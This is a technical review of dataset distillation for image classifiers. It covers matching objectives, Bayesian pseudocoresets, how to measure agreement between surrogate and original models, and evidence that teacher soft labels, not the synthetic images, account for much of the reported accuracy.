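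The method also restricts what the images can look like. It stores each image as a stack of layers with resolutions from 1 × 1 to 256 × 256, enlarges the layers to full size and adds them together. The search starts with the coarsest layer and gradually introduces finer ones. The method also uses a colour representation designed to reduce colour biases, and applies random crops, flips and noise at every step. These measures help the images work with other feature extractors and also make the images look more realistic. The realism therefore comes partly from the constraints, which matters when the images are used as evidence about the model.

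### Methods for large datasets

Matching methods need a lot of computing power on large datasets. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Grounding and Enhancing Informativeness and Utility in Dataset Distillation* that a leading trajectory-matching method needs more than four 80 GB graphics processors to make 50 images per class for Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small photographs. They focus on teacher-based methods, which first train a teacher model on the real data and then use it to make the synthetic images.

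SRe2L (2023), short for "squeeze, recover and relabel", is an early example. The squeeze stage trains the teacher. The recover stage optimises images until the teacher assigns them to the intended class and they produce activation statistics in the teacher that resemble those of real data. The relabel stage gives the images soft labels from the teacher. The method doesn't train a surrogate while optimising the images, so it needs much less compute than methods that do.

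RDED (2024) builds artificial images from pieces of real photographs. It takes random crops, keeps those with the lowest cross-entropy loss under the teacher, and assembles several into one image, again with soft labels.

Wang, Yang and colleagues find that random crops often miss the object that defines the class. Their method, InfoUtil, chooses crops using Shapley values from game theory, which divide credit for the teacher's output among the parts of an image. Calculating these values exactly for an image divided into 16 patches would take 2¹⁶, or 65,536, runs of the network, so they use an approximation. They then keep the crops that produce the largest gradients.

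Other recent methods use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Su, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models as Dataset Distillation Priors*, steer generation towards images whose features, as computed by the diffusion model itself, resemble those of the real training images. They consider it an advantage that the resulting images reflect the data and not a particular classifier. This is a drawback for summarising what a particular classifier learned, because the method uses no information about that classifier.

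### The objective that would reward the same mistakes

| Method | What the objective compares | Models trained on the full data that it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Performance matching | The surrogate's outputs and the correct labels, on real data | None |
| Gradient matching | Gradients on real and synthetic images | None |
| Distribution matching | Average features in random networks | None |
| Trajectory matching | Weights after a stretch of training | Many, at points during training |
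| Linear gradient matching | Gradients of random linear probes | None, apart from the fixed feature extractor |
| SRe2L and RDED | The teacher's outputs on candidate images and the intended classes | The teacher |
| Diffusion guidance | Features of generated and real images | None, apart from the diffusion model |

None of these objectives directly rewards a surrogate for making the original model's mistakes. A perfect trajectory match would reproduce them, since identical weights give identical predictions, but an imperfect match may or may not. In the two-weight example, (3, 3) and (2, 4) are equally far from the target (3, 4), so both have L = 0.04. Suppose the classifier picks a class by the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. For the input (1, −0.9), the sum is −0.6 with the target weights and −1.6 with (2, 4), so both give the same class. With (3, 3), the sum is +0.3, which gives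 the other class.

A teacher's soft labels contain some of its errors, but they record its outputs only on the synthetic images. The surrogate still has to generalise from those images to real ones.

To reward agreement directly, the objective has to compare the outputs of the two models on real inputs:

minimise the average over real inputs x of KL(p_original(x) ‖ p_surrogate(x))

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that a model gives for x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. For class probabilities p and q, it equals Σ p log(p/q).

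Suppose the original model gives an open-topped four a 90% probability of being a nine and a 10% probability of being a four. On this objective, a surrogate that copies these probabilities has a loss of 0, while one that swaps them, and so gets the digit right, has a loss of 1.76. Under performance matching, the copy has the higher loss, at 2.30 compared with 0.11.

This objective needs no correct labels, so the inputs could include blurred or unusual images if agreement on such images is important. If the original model is usually right, its mistakes make up only a small share of the average, so a user who cares about them would have to give them extra weight.

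Several papers state a goal close to this one, but their methods optimise something else. *Distill Gold from Massive Ores* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes equal outputs on real data throughout training as the ultimate target of gradient, feature and trajectory matching. Wang, Yang and colleagues define the goal as a small difference between the two models' losses on each test example. Two models could meet that goal and still make different mistakes, because they can give the correct class the same low probability but prefer different wrong classes. Cazenavette and colleagues tried to match the networks' logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities, but saw no clear improvement. They suspect that working back from outputs to weights made the optimisation harder.

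*Dataset Distillation via Adversarial Prediction Matching* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023; a different group from the one behind the kernel results above) comes closer. Its stated objective is the difference in logits between a model trained on the full set and one trained on the synthetic set, averaged over the real data distribution. The group considers this too computationally demanding to minimise directly, because it requires differentiating through the second model's whole training and covering every likely image.

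Their substitute method alternates between two steps. It first trains a new network to copy a teacher's logits on the synthetic images, saving five snapshots along the way. It then changes the images to increase the disagreement between the teacher and the snapshots, which moves them towards cases the new network has not yet learned to copy. A second term keeps the teacher's confidence in each image's class high. After 2,500 rounds, the teacher supplies the final labels.

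The procedure relies on a conjecture that these hard cases account for most of the disagreement on real data. It trains the teachers on real images and starts the synthetic images from real ones, but it never measures the disagreement on real images. It also draws from a pool of 100 teachers, so the target is a typical fully trained model rather than a specific one. Accuracy rose with the number of teachers, though ten did almost as well as 100. A summary of one original model would use that model as the only teacher, which would probably lower accuracy. The main experiments report accuracy and how well the synthetic sets rank different network designs, but not agreement.

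Even with the right objective, a small set may be unable to match every output. Xu and colleagues use a theory of how outputs change during training to analyse a network with a single output. At any moment, the changes in its outputs across all real inputs are a combination of patterns, one for each synthetic example. Ten synthetic images can therefore change the outputs on 50,000 photographs in at most ten independent ways at once.

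Xu and colleagues recommend removing real examples with high loss before distillation. For gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with one synthetic image per class, they could remove 99.5% of the photographs without reducing the surrogate's accuracy. But high-loss examples are the ones networks predict poorly, so removing them may discard the cases that would reveal the original model's mistakes.

### Bayesian pseudocoresets

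Bayesian statistics offers a more formal definition of a faithful summary. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights, and combines it with the data to get a posterior, which describes how plausible each set of weights is given the data:

p(θ | T) ∝ p(θ) × product over the data of p(y | x, θ)

Manousakas and colleagues introduced the Bayesian pseudocoreset in 2020. It is a synthetic set S for which the posterior over model parameters θ approximates the posterior given the full training set T. Kim and colleagues describe the method as minimising KL(p(θ | S) ‖ p(θ | T)).

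The regression example shows how this differs from matching a single model. If the noise in the targets has a known Gaussian distribution, the posterior depends on the data only through XᵀX and Xᵀy, so the two synthetic rows reproduce it exactly under any prior. Two points on the fitted line give the same best line but a different amount of uncertainty about it.

A posterior determines the average prediction for any input and how uncertain that prediction is. Two datasets with the same posterior therefore lead to the same predictions on every input, including unusual ones. Matching the posterior thus preserves both predictions and responses to changed conditions, but for a whole distribution of models rather than one trained network.

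Ten synthetic images would normally leave much more uncertainty than 60,000 real ones. The pseudocoreset formula in *ByPE-VAE* (2021) compensates by weighting each synthetic point, so that one point can count as many points. Kim and colleagues found that such weights made little difference in their experiments and left them out.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Suppose the full posterior contains two groups of networks, one that recognises ships by their hulls and one that recognises them by the water. Minimising reverse KL, the 2020 objective, tends to concentrate the synthetic set's posterior on one group and can leave out the other. Forward KL, which swaps the two posteriors, penalises leaving out either group, so Kim and colleagues suggest it may be the better choice.

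Kim and colleagues also connect pseudocoresets to the methods above. Near the end of training, and with Gaussian approximations to the posterior, gradient matching approximates a step of reverse KL minimisation. Trajectory matching corresponds to minimising the Wasserstein distance, another measure of the difference between distributions. These results give the older objectives some justification, but the Gaussian approximations are crude for deep networks. *Bayesian Pseudo-Coresets via Contrastive Divergence* (2023) notes that nobody knows how accurate they are or how much they affect the result.

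Similar weights also don't guarantee similar predictions, so *Function Space Bayesian Pseudocoreset for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2023) compares distributions over the functions that networks compute. This is closer to rewarding agreement between predictions, but the paper's practical method evaluates the functions only at the synthetic inputs.

### What the maker has to choose

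The number of images per class limits how much the set can represent. It also affects what each image contains, because most methods optimise all the images together. The first image in a set of ten is generally not the one that would work best alone. The prediction-matching method of Chen and colleagues is more flexible. When they made several groups of images separately and merged them, the result did as well as a set made all at once. This was not true of the three other methods they tested.

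A hard label gives only the class name, so all other information in the set has to be in the images. Soft labels are part of the summary, so anyone inspecting the set needs to see them as well as the images.

The number of training steps determines which part of training the images help with. Chen and colleagues made sets using snapshots from a single epoch, such as epoch 100, and trained new networks on them. The gradients were large only around that epoch, but they were steadier when the snapshots came from five epochs. The learning rate also matters, because performance matching and trajectory matching both optimise it along with the pixels. A set published without its learning rate and number of steps is therefore incomplete.

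Synthetic images made for one fixed set of starting weights can target a specific network, but they then also encode those weights, as the noise-like digits of 2018 did. Images made using random starts work for many networks, so they describe what such networks typically learn rather than what one network learned. Networks trained on the full data from different starts disagree on some inputs, so a surrogate trained from a random start can't be expected to match one original model more closely than those networks match each other.

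## Comparing the surrogate's predictions with the original model's

Running the original model on a synthetic set takes seconds and needs no retraining, but it is a much weaker test than training surrogates and comparing their predictions with the original model's.

### Running the original model on the synthetic set

Networks of four different designs, all trained on real CIFAR-10 photographs, recognised most of the synthetic images that Yang and colleagues tested. Yang and colleagues also took the features that a ResNet-18, a common image network, computes just before its output layer and projected them onto a two-dimensional map. Most synthetic images landed in the cluster of real test photographs of their own class. The network's internal response to a synthetic frog is therefore close to its response to a real one, even if a person can't see a frog in the image.

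This shows that the model classifies the set correctly, but a set can pass the test and still contain very little of what the model learned. Ten ordinary training photographs per class would pass, since a fully trained network usually classifies nearly all its training images correctly. But a new network trained on ten random photographs per class reached only 26% accuracy in the experiments of Cazenavette and colleagues described earlier. The test is also circular for teacher-based methods such as SRe2L, because they use the same test to make their images.

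### How much accuracy reveals about agreement

Training surrogates on the synthetic set and measuring their agreement with the original model is a stronger test than comparing accuracy alone. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which a surrogate and the original model predict the same class, right or wrong. The two models' accuracies limit how high or low their agreement can be, but often leave a wide range of possible values.

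Call the two accuracies a and b. The models' errors together cover at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the inputs, so both models are right on at least a + b − 1 of them, and they agree on all of those. They disagree wherever exactly one of them is right, which has to happen on at least |a − b| of the inputs. Therefore

a + b − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |a − b|

Suppose the original model is right on 83% of test images and the surrogate on 75%. Their agreement can be anywhere from 58% to 92%, as these counts for 10,000 test images show:

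| How the errors overlap | Both right | Only the original right | Only the surrogate right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 5,800 | 2,500 | 1,700 | 0 | 58% |
| Independently | 6,225 | 2,075 | 1,275 | 425 | About 63% |
| Completely, with the same wrong classes | 7,500 | 800 | 0 | 1,700 | 92% |

If the two models' errors were independent, both models would be right on 62.25% of the images. They would also sometimes pick the same wrong class, which would add about half a percentage point to their agreement if there are ten classes and the errors are spread evenly.

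All three surrogates have the same accuracy. The one in the bottom row repeats every mistake the original model makes and adds 800 of its own, while the one in the top row correctly classifies every image that the original gets wrong. The possible range of agreement is narrower for easy datasets. If both models are 99% accurate, they agree on at least 98% of inputs, but if both are 60% accurate, they could agree on as few as 20%.

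Agreement tends to rise with accuracy, so an agreement score also needs a baseline. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of inputs. The 75% model must agree with the 95% model on at least 70% because of their accuracies alone, so this higher agreement does not show that one is a copy of the other.

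### The retraining test

A reasonable procedure is as follows:

1. Train several surrogates on the synthetic set, say five, from different random seeds. Use the learning rate, number of steps and soft labels that belong to the set.
2. Run each surrogate and the original model on the same held-out real inputs, and calculate their agreement.
3. Train more models on the full dataset from different seeds, and measure how often they agree with the original. This is the ceiling.
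4. Train surrogates on random real subsets, and measure their agreement with the original. This is the floor.
5. Break the results down by class, and by whether the original model was right or wrong.
6. Compare the models' output probabilities as well as their predicted classes.

In step 1, the images should stay as raw numbers, because Yang and colleagues found pixel values outside the range that an ordinary image file can store. For one method, clipping those values to the normal range cut the surrogate's accuracy from 58% to 44%.

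The most agreement we can expect between a surrogate and the original model is sometimes well below 100%, because even retraining on the full dataset can change some predictions. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained pairs of networks with the same design, data and starting weights, changing only the order of the training examples. The networks disagreed on 4.5% of test images for SVHN, the house-number dataset, and on 15.3% for Tiny ImageNet. A surrogate that agreed with the original on 85% of Tiny ImageNet test images would therefore match it about as well as a second full training run.

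The comparison also depends on which random subset sets the floor. A subset with as many images as the synthetic set shows whether the synthetic images are better than the same number of real ones. But surrogates trained on it will usually be less accurate than those trained on the synthetic set, and this alone lowers their agreement with the original model. A larger random subset, chosen so that its surrogates are as accurate as the synthetic set's, gives a fairer comparison. To match accuracy in this way, Yang and colleagues trained 520 networks on random subsets containing 0.5% to 5% of the training data, and compared each distilled surrogate only with the 20 to 30 networks whose accuracy was within one percentage point of its own.

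Suppose the original model is 83% accurate, and other models trained on the full dataset agree with it on 88% of inputs. Suppose also that surrogates trained on the synthetic set are 75% accurate and agree with the original on 77% of inputs, while equally accurate surrogates trained on real subsets agree with it on 76%. The synthetic set would then be an efficient way to reach 75% accuracy, but it would convey almost nothing specific to the original model.

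If the original model was the teacher used to make the synthetic set, another useful control is a second set made from a different full-data model. Stanton and colleagues use a similar control, comparing each student with a second student trained in the same way from an unrelated teacher. If the surrogates from both sets agree with the original equally often, the agreement comes from general competence at the task.

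#### Breaking the result down

The cases that the original model gets wrong, 1,700 in the example above, are the most informative. If errors were independent and spread over ten classes, the surrogate would pick the same wrong class on only about 47 of them, or 3%, whereas a perfect copy would do so on all of them. Real models fall in between because some images are confusing for any model, so the rate of matching errors needs the same ceiling and floor as overall agreement. This rate is also less precise because there are fewer cases. Its standard error is about 1.2 percentage points for a rate near 50% on 1,700 images, compared with 0.4 points for an overall agreement near 80% on 10,000.

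An average can also hide differences between classes. *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) compares teachers with smaller students, training each five times and testing whether each class's accuracy changed significantly relative to overall accuracy. In one ImageNet comparison, overall accuracy fell only from 81.0% for the teacher to 78.8% for the student, but 397 of the 1,000 classes changed significantly. At the 5% threshold used, about 50 would do so by chance. The paper also counts the two models' disagreements in each class, which is a convenient format for step 5.

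Output probabilities matter because two models can choose the same class with very different confidence. The usual summary averages KL(p_original ‖ p_surrogate), the divergence defined in the previous section, over test inputs. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (Lamb, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how much an average over ordinary test images can miss with a teacher and student that both classify a handwritten digit as a 3 with similar, high confidence. After tiny changes to the pixels, the student classifies one version as an 8 while the teacher still classifies it as a 3. On another version, both predict a 3 but their confidence differs widely.

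Lamb and colleagues propose a stricter standard. They call a student model an (ε, δ)-faithful imitator of its teacher around an input if, for any change to the input of size ε or less, the two models' probabilities for each class differ by at most δ. Finding the smallest valid δ exactly is hard, so they compute a lower bound by searching for the worst change, and an upper bound by replacing the networks' non-linear parts with linear limits. Only the upper bound guarantees that the two models stay that close. The same calculation would work for an original model and a surrogate, at least for small networks.

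### The warning from knowledge distillation

Knowledge distillation is in some ways an easier version of the same problem, because the student is trained on the teacher's outputs for a large dataset. Stanton and colleagues tested how closely students match their teachers. In their main experiments, the students trained only on the teacher's probabilities, without the correct labels. Many had the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible in principle.

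On a simple task, a student network closely reproduced its teacher's predictions. The teacher, a LeNet trained on 200 MNIST digits, reached about 85% accuracy. The student, an identical network, was trained on the teacher's outputs for the 60,000 MNIST training images plus up to 697,932 images from a related dataset. With enough images, it agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test digits, so it had also copied most of the teacher's mistakes.

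On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the results were much worse. When a ResNet-56 learned from another ResNet-56, agreement stayed below 80% even after Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 generated images to the training data. They then used the averaged output of five networks as the teacher and tried many ways of varying the images, the best of which reached 86% agreement. Students trained to copy an unrelated teacher often agreed with this teacher nearly as well.

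The same gap appeared on ImageNet and on IMDB film reviews, a text dataset with two classes:

| Dataset and teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Highest agreement these accuracies allow | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one network | 74.8% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet, five networks averaged | 76.7% | 75.6% | 98.9% | 88.4% |
| IMDB, one network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 99.0% | 86.5% |
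| IMDB, five networks averaged | 82.2% | 81.2% | 99.0% | 90.8% |

The single-network students were slightly more accurate than their teachers, so they had not copied them perfectly. In the CIFAR-100 experiment with one teacher network, adding generated images raised the student's agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy. Choosing the training data by accuracy would therefore have produced the less faithful student.

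Stanton and colleagues considered two main explanations for the gap. One was that the training inputs didn't determine the teacher's behaviour elsewhere, but more varied inputs helped only a little, not enough to explain the gap. The other, which had stronger evidence, was that training failed to find a good match even on the inputs it used. A ResNet-20 student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only 79% of its own training images after 300 epochs, and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement came close to 100% only when the student's starting weights were a mixture with at least 37.5% of the teacher's final weights. Starting from the teacher's initial weights didn't change test agreement, which stayed at about 77%.

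A surrogate trained on a few hundred synthetic images, by contrast, can usually fit them easily, but so few images leave its predictions on most real inputs undetermined. Stanton and colleagues' student models needed many thousands of examples to reach 80% or 90% agreement. This is a reason to doubt that a small set does better, but not proof, because their inputs were not optimised to shape the student's training. The exact constructions for linear models show that well-chosen points can sometimes achieve what many ordinary ones can't.

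### Recent evidence on the gap

Mason-Williams and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison with more controls, training more than 4,000 networks on images, audio and text. In the main experiments, the students had the same architecture and starting weights as the teacher. On Tiny ImageNet, a student trained mostly on the teacher's outputs disagreed with the teacher on 15.1% of test images. That was barely less than the 15.3% for the retrained network mentioned above, which was trained on the data without those outputs.

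The result changed when the teacher was trained on randomly altered photographs. The student then disagreed with the teacher on 13.6% of test images, and the retrained control disagreed with it on 19.6%. A likely reason is that the first teacher had fitted 99.98% of its training images, so its outputs on them were almost the same as the correct labels. The second had fitted only 84%, so its outputs reflected more of its own behaviour. Agreement between full-data runs is therefore a reference point rather than a strict limit, since a surrogate that learns from the original's outputs can exceed it.

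Most of the extra agreement was on the teacher's mistakes. For students of the second teacher, agreement on cases the teacher got wrong was about 12 percentage points higher than for the best control. Overall agreement was about 6 points higher, which implies a gain of only around 3 points on cases the teacher got right. Some of this gap is expected, because accurate models already agree on most of the cases they get right, which leaves less room for improvement. Mason-Williams and colleagues treat copied errors as a safety concern, but a faithful summary of a model should reproduce its errors.

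They also trained networks after replacing the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class, which contain no information about the teacher. In the second Tiny ImageNet experiment, one such network reached 65.7% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for the student that learned mostly from the teacher. But it disagreed with the teacher on 24.0% of images, more than the student did, so ranking the two by accuracy would put the less faithful network first.

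Other recent papers disagree about how closely accuracy tracks agreement. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that the performance gain from distillation correlates strongly with agreement when the student and teacher share an architecture, although agreement always falls short of 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation for language models. The strength of the link seems to depend on the setting, so high accuracy can't replace measuring agreement. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) also argues that a retained score should not be the default evidence of successful distillation.

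### Agreement figures for synthetic sets

There appear to be no published figures for how often surrogates from current dataset distillation methods agree with the fully trained original model, though some may exist in an appendix or under another name. *Difficulty-Aware Statistical Matching for Dataset Distillation* (2026) notes that the usual measure of quality is still the surrogate's test performance.

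The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who counted matching predictions for surrogates from several methods. However, they compared these surrogates with early-stopped models and models trained on subsets, all of similar accuracy, and not with the fully trained model. They also plotted the counts as distributions and gave no table of agreement rates.

Two papers from 2026 examine the networks' internal workings as well as their accuracy. Kinoshita and colleagues passed real and synthetic images through a reference network and measured the overlap between the main feature directions that each set produced. Surrogates trained on synthetic sets with more overlap tended to be more accurate. This suggests that the synthetic images preserve features relevant to the task, but two classifiers can use the same features and still have different boundaries between classes.

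Li, Ogawa and Haseyama (2026), in *The Composition Gap in Dataset Distillation*, measured how far the weights after a short stretch of training on synthetic data are from those after training on real data. They studied what happens when two organisations distil their data separately and a user trains on both synthetic sets together. Even if each set is exact on its own, the combination may not be. In a model with one weight, for example, each training step on one organisation's data might reduce the weight's distance from its best value to 0.9 of what it was, while each step on the other's data might reduce it to 0.7. Two steps on the first organisation's data would then leave 0.81 of the distance, two steps on the second's would leave 0.49, and each synthetic set would match its organisation's result in one step. On the combined real data, each step would leave 0.8 of the distance, so two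 steps would leave 0.64, but one step on the combined synthetic sets would leave 0.65, the average of 0.81 and 0.49.

In Li and colleagues' experiments with real networks, closeness in weights and accuracy often did not go together. When the two sources had different mixes of classes, adjusting the class weights of the combined synthetic sets removed 15% to 25% of the squared error in the network's weights, with no detectable change in accuracy. They conclude that faithful training and good accuracy are separate requirements, and that users should test a combined set as a whole. Their measurements cover only a few training steps, so they don't show how often the finished models would make the same predictions.

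## Separating what the examples teach from what their labels teach

A surrogate can closely match the original model without learning much from the synthetic images. If a teacher supplied soft labels, the surrogate also trained on the teacher's outputs, which may explain most of the match.

### How soft labels bypass the images

Once a teacher-based method such as SRe2L has made its images for ImageNet-1K, the surrogate usually trains on them like this:

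1. Random crops and flips turn every image into a new view on each pass through the set. CutMix, another common alteration, pastes a patch of one image onto another.
2. The teacher gives each view its own soft label, a list of 1,000 probabilities.
3. The surrogate trains to reproduce those probabilities.

Steps 2 and 3 are ordinary knowledge distillation. SRe2L makes 300 soft labels per image, so at 50 images per class, its 50,000 images come with 15 million labels containing 15 billion probabilities. With hard labels, the surrogate would get 50,000 class names.

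A soft label also contains information about classes other than the one pictured, such as how much a handwritten 3 resembles an 8.

Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, tested how much a surrogate can learn about a class from the labels of other classes' photographs. They took random training photographs from Tiny ImageNet and gave them soft labels from a teacher. When they removed every photograph of one class but kept its probabilities in the labels of the other photographs, the surrogate's accuracy on that class fell only a little. When they instead kept the photographs of the class, with their full labels, but set its probability to zero in the labels of all other photographs, accuracy on the class fell drastically, and it dropped to zero with one image per class.

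A surrogate can therefore recognise a class that appears in none of its training images, so searching those images would reveal nothing the original model had learned about that class.

Qin and colleagues also checked that the individual probabilities matter, not just that the labels are soft. When they swapped one of the largest probabilities in each label with the smallest, accuracy dropped significantly. They then used a barely trained teacher with 11% accuracy. A surrogate needed about 10 photographs per class to match the teacher when each label included all 200 probabilities, but about 40 when it included only the 32 largest.

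### Random photographs and noise

If a surrogate's accuracy comes mostly from the labels, ordinary photographs with the same kind of labels should train it about as well as synthetic images. Qin and colleagues found that they did on ImageNet-1K. With 50 random photographs per class and hard labels, a ResNet-18 reached 20.4% accuracy. A single soft label per photograph raised this to 47.9%. With SRe2L's labelling procedure, the random photographs gave 54.3%, compared with 46.8% for SRe2L's synthetic images. At 200 images per class the two were nearly equal, at 57.7% and 57.0%. SRe2L's images were ahead only at one image per class, where both surrogates were below 3%.

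*DD-Ranking* (2025), a benchmark for distillation methods, went further and attached soft labels to random noise. Surrogates trained on the noise classified real images well above chance. Noise contains no information about what a frog or a ship looks like, so the surrogates must have learned this from the teacher's labels. But approaching the accuracy of full training requires images that at least resemble real ones.

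The benchmark also measures "improvement over random", which is the accuracy of a surrogate trained on the synthetic set minus that of one trained on equally many random photographs with the same type of label and the same training recipe. Across seven methods on ImageNet-1K at 1, 10 and 50 IPC, this difference was negative in 20 of the 21 cases. At 50 IPC, the shortfall ranged from 0.1 points for the best method to 13.2 points for SRe2L.

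Augmentation, the random altering of images during training, contributes to the confound because it gives the teacher new views to label. EDC, the best of the seven methods, reached 48.6% accuracy at 10 images per class (IPC) with augmentation and 12.5% without it. RDED fell from 42.0% to 15.3%. But without augmentation, RDED's images beat random photographs by 5.6 points at 10 IPC, an advantage that the usual training recipe had hidden.

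### The same images under three kinds of label

Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*, trained a ResNet-18 on the same ImageNet-1K image sets with three kinds of label: hard labels, one fixed soft label per image, and a new soft label for every augmented view. The table below shows results for SRe2L, RDED, random photographs and their strongest coreset, which contains photographs whose difficulty suits the size of the set. The EL2N score measures difficulty as the average distance during training between a model's predicted probabilities and the correct label. The last row shows training on the full dataset with the same amount of computation.

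| Training set | Hard labels, 50 IPC | One soft label per image, 50 IPC | New soft label per view, 50 IPC | Hard labels, 100 IPC | New soft label per view, 100 IPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRe2L | 9.79% | 27.64% | 52.58% | 14.89% | 61.38% |
| Random photographs | 28.52% | 48.49% | 58.10% | 40.89% | 62.87% |
| RDED | 38.49% | 38.78% | 54.42% | 44.36% | 58.61% |
| Best EL2N coreset | 38.06% | 48.76% | 59.16% | 47.18% | 63.32% |
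| Full dataset | 62.50% | 62.50% | 62.50% | 65.91% | 65.91% |

With hard labels and 50 images per class (IPC), accuracy depends heavily on the choice of images. RDED's images train a network almost four times as accurate as SRe2L's, which do much worse than random photographs. With a new soft label for every view, the accuracies from the four small sets are within 7 points of each other, and within 5 at 100 IPC.

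At 100 images per class, SRe2L's synthetic images reach 61.38% with soft labels, less than 5 points below the full dataset, but only 14.89% with hard labels. Random photographs reach 62.87% with soft labels, so SRe2L's high accuracy doesn't show that its images contain most of what a network learns from ImageNet.

The type of label can reverse a ranking. RDED's images score 10 points higher than random photographs with hard labels, but 10 points lower with one soft label per image. Switching from hard to soft labels adds 20 points for random photographs but only 0.3 for RDED. This may be because RDED picks crops that the teacher classifies confidently, so the teacher's soft labels for them are already close to hard labels.

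Dey and colleagues also varied the number of photographs from 10 to 700 per class and the amount of training from the equivalent of 2 to 50 passes through the full dataset. When each view of a photograph got a new soft label, accuracy depended mainly on how long the surrogate trained. Above about 10 photographs per class, the choice and number of photographs hardly mattered.

With fixed soft labels, the number of photographs still mattered, but the choice of photographs made little difference. To find out why, they adapted the EL2N score to soft labels:

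score(x) = (1/T) × average over training of ‖p(x) − q(x)‖

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the surrogate gives for image x, q(x) is the teacher's list, and T is a constant that controls how evenly the probabilities are spread. The score estimates how strongly an image influences training. The scores varied widely between photographs with hard labels but were similar with soft labels. Most photographs therefore contributed about equally when the labels were soft, so choosing them well made little difference.

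### Synthetic sets and coresets

RDED and the EL2N coreset were almost level with hard labels at 50 IPC. A broader comparison from June 2026 gives coresets a clearer lead. Mittal, Mehra and Kimball (2026), in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification*, tested seven recent distillation methods and four ways of choosing real photographs, including random choice. They used ImageNet-1K and two of its subsets, ImageNet-100 with 100 classes and ImageNette with ten easy ones. Surrogates trained with hard labels, with soft labels from one teacher, or with a combination of hard labels and soft labels from four teachers. These are the ImageNet-1K results for a ResNet-18:

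| Labels | IPC | Best synthetic set | Random photographs | Best coreset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10 | 15.6% | 9.3% | 18.9% |
| Hard | 50 | 39.3% | 39.2% | 43.5% |
| One teacher | 10 | 46.0% | 44.6% | 46.9% |
| One teacher | 50 | 60.4% | 60.6% | 61.0% |
| Four teachers | 10 | 51.2% | 50.8% | 51.4% |
| Four teachers | 50 | 59.8% | 60.5% | 60.7% |

With hard labels, the best coreset beats the best synthetic set by 3 to 4 points. At 50 images per class, even randomly chosen photographs match the best of the seven distillation methods. When teacher models provide the labels, the differences shrink to about a point, similar to what Dey and colleagues found.

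A coreset method called AUM performed best with hard labels. It trains a model on the full dataset and records how far, on average, the score for a photograph's correct class exceeds the highest score for any other class. It then discards the hardest photographs, which are often mislabelled, and samples evenly from the rest.

Mittal and colleagues tuned the share of examples to discard using hard-label accuracy. At 10 IPC, AUM's accuracy ranged from 10.1% to 18.4% across the five values they tried, and three of the five fell below the best synthetic set's 15.6%. At 50 IPC, it ranged from 40.4% to 43.5%, and every value beat the best synthetic set. The coreset's lead is therefore more robust to this setting at 50 IPC than at 10 IPC.

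On ImageNet-100 with hard labels, the best coresets beat the distilled sets 28.1% to 24.7% at 10 IPC and 53.0% to 49.5% at 50 IPC. Part of this comparison is less reliable because some distillation methods had no published set for ImageNet-100, so Mittal and colleagues took the matching classes from sets made for all 1,000 classes.

ImageNette is a partial exception. With hard labels at 10 IPC, a ResNet-18 trained on the best synthetic set reached 60.0%, compared with 57.8% for the best coreset. Synthetic sets also led at 10 IPC with four teachers. At 50 IPC with hard labels, the coresets were ahead again, by 81.7% to 77.2%.

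Six of the seven distillation methods use diffusion models, typically ones already trained on the full dataset. Hard labels remove a teacher's influence but not what the diffusion model contributes to the images.

Accuracies from different papers are hard to compare directly. For a ResNet-18 trained with hard labels on 50 random ImageNet photographs per class, Qin and colleagues report 20.4%, Dey and colleagues 28.5%, and Mittal and colleagues 39.2%. Random photographs are much the same in all three papers, so the gap of almost 19 points comes mostly from differences in how they trained the network. A synthetic set that reached 35% with hard labels would be almost 15 points above the first figure but about 4 points below the last.

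### Where the images do contribute

Synthetic images compare better with real photographs on small datasets with small networks. Dey and colleagues tested trajectory matching and DATM on Tiny ImageNet with a four-layer convolutional network. DATM is a variant of trajectory matching that restricts which part of training it matches and optimises soft labels along with the images. With hard labels at 10 IPC, trajectory matching reached 20.1% accuracy and DATM 19.3%, compared with 6.9% for random photographs and 11.4% for K-centers, a coreset method that chooses photographs as different from each other as possible. At 50 IPC, the two synthetic sets still led K-centers by 6 to 7.5 points.

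The synthetic images' lead over the same number of photographs almost vanished when Dey and colleagues gave every set one fixed soft label per image from the same teacher. At 10 images per class, trajectory matching reached 26.1% accuracy and DATM 28.4%, compared with 26.1% for random photographs and 27.1% for photographs selected by K-centers. At 50 images per class, all four were between 36.4% and 37.5%.

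That test replaced DATM's own labels, which are part of what DATM produces. *DD-Ranking* kept them, and DATM was 14.2 points ahead of random photographs on Tiny ImageNet at 10 IPC. Dey and colleagues measured what the images contribute when every set has equally good labels, while *DD-Ranking* measured the images and labels together.

Synthetic images have their largest advantage at one image per class, the size a person could most easily inspect. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues found that training on one random photograph per class with a soft label gave 21.1% accuracy. Trajectory matching reaches 46.3% at that size with hard labels, so its lead can't come from a teacher's labels.

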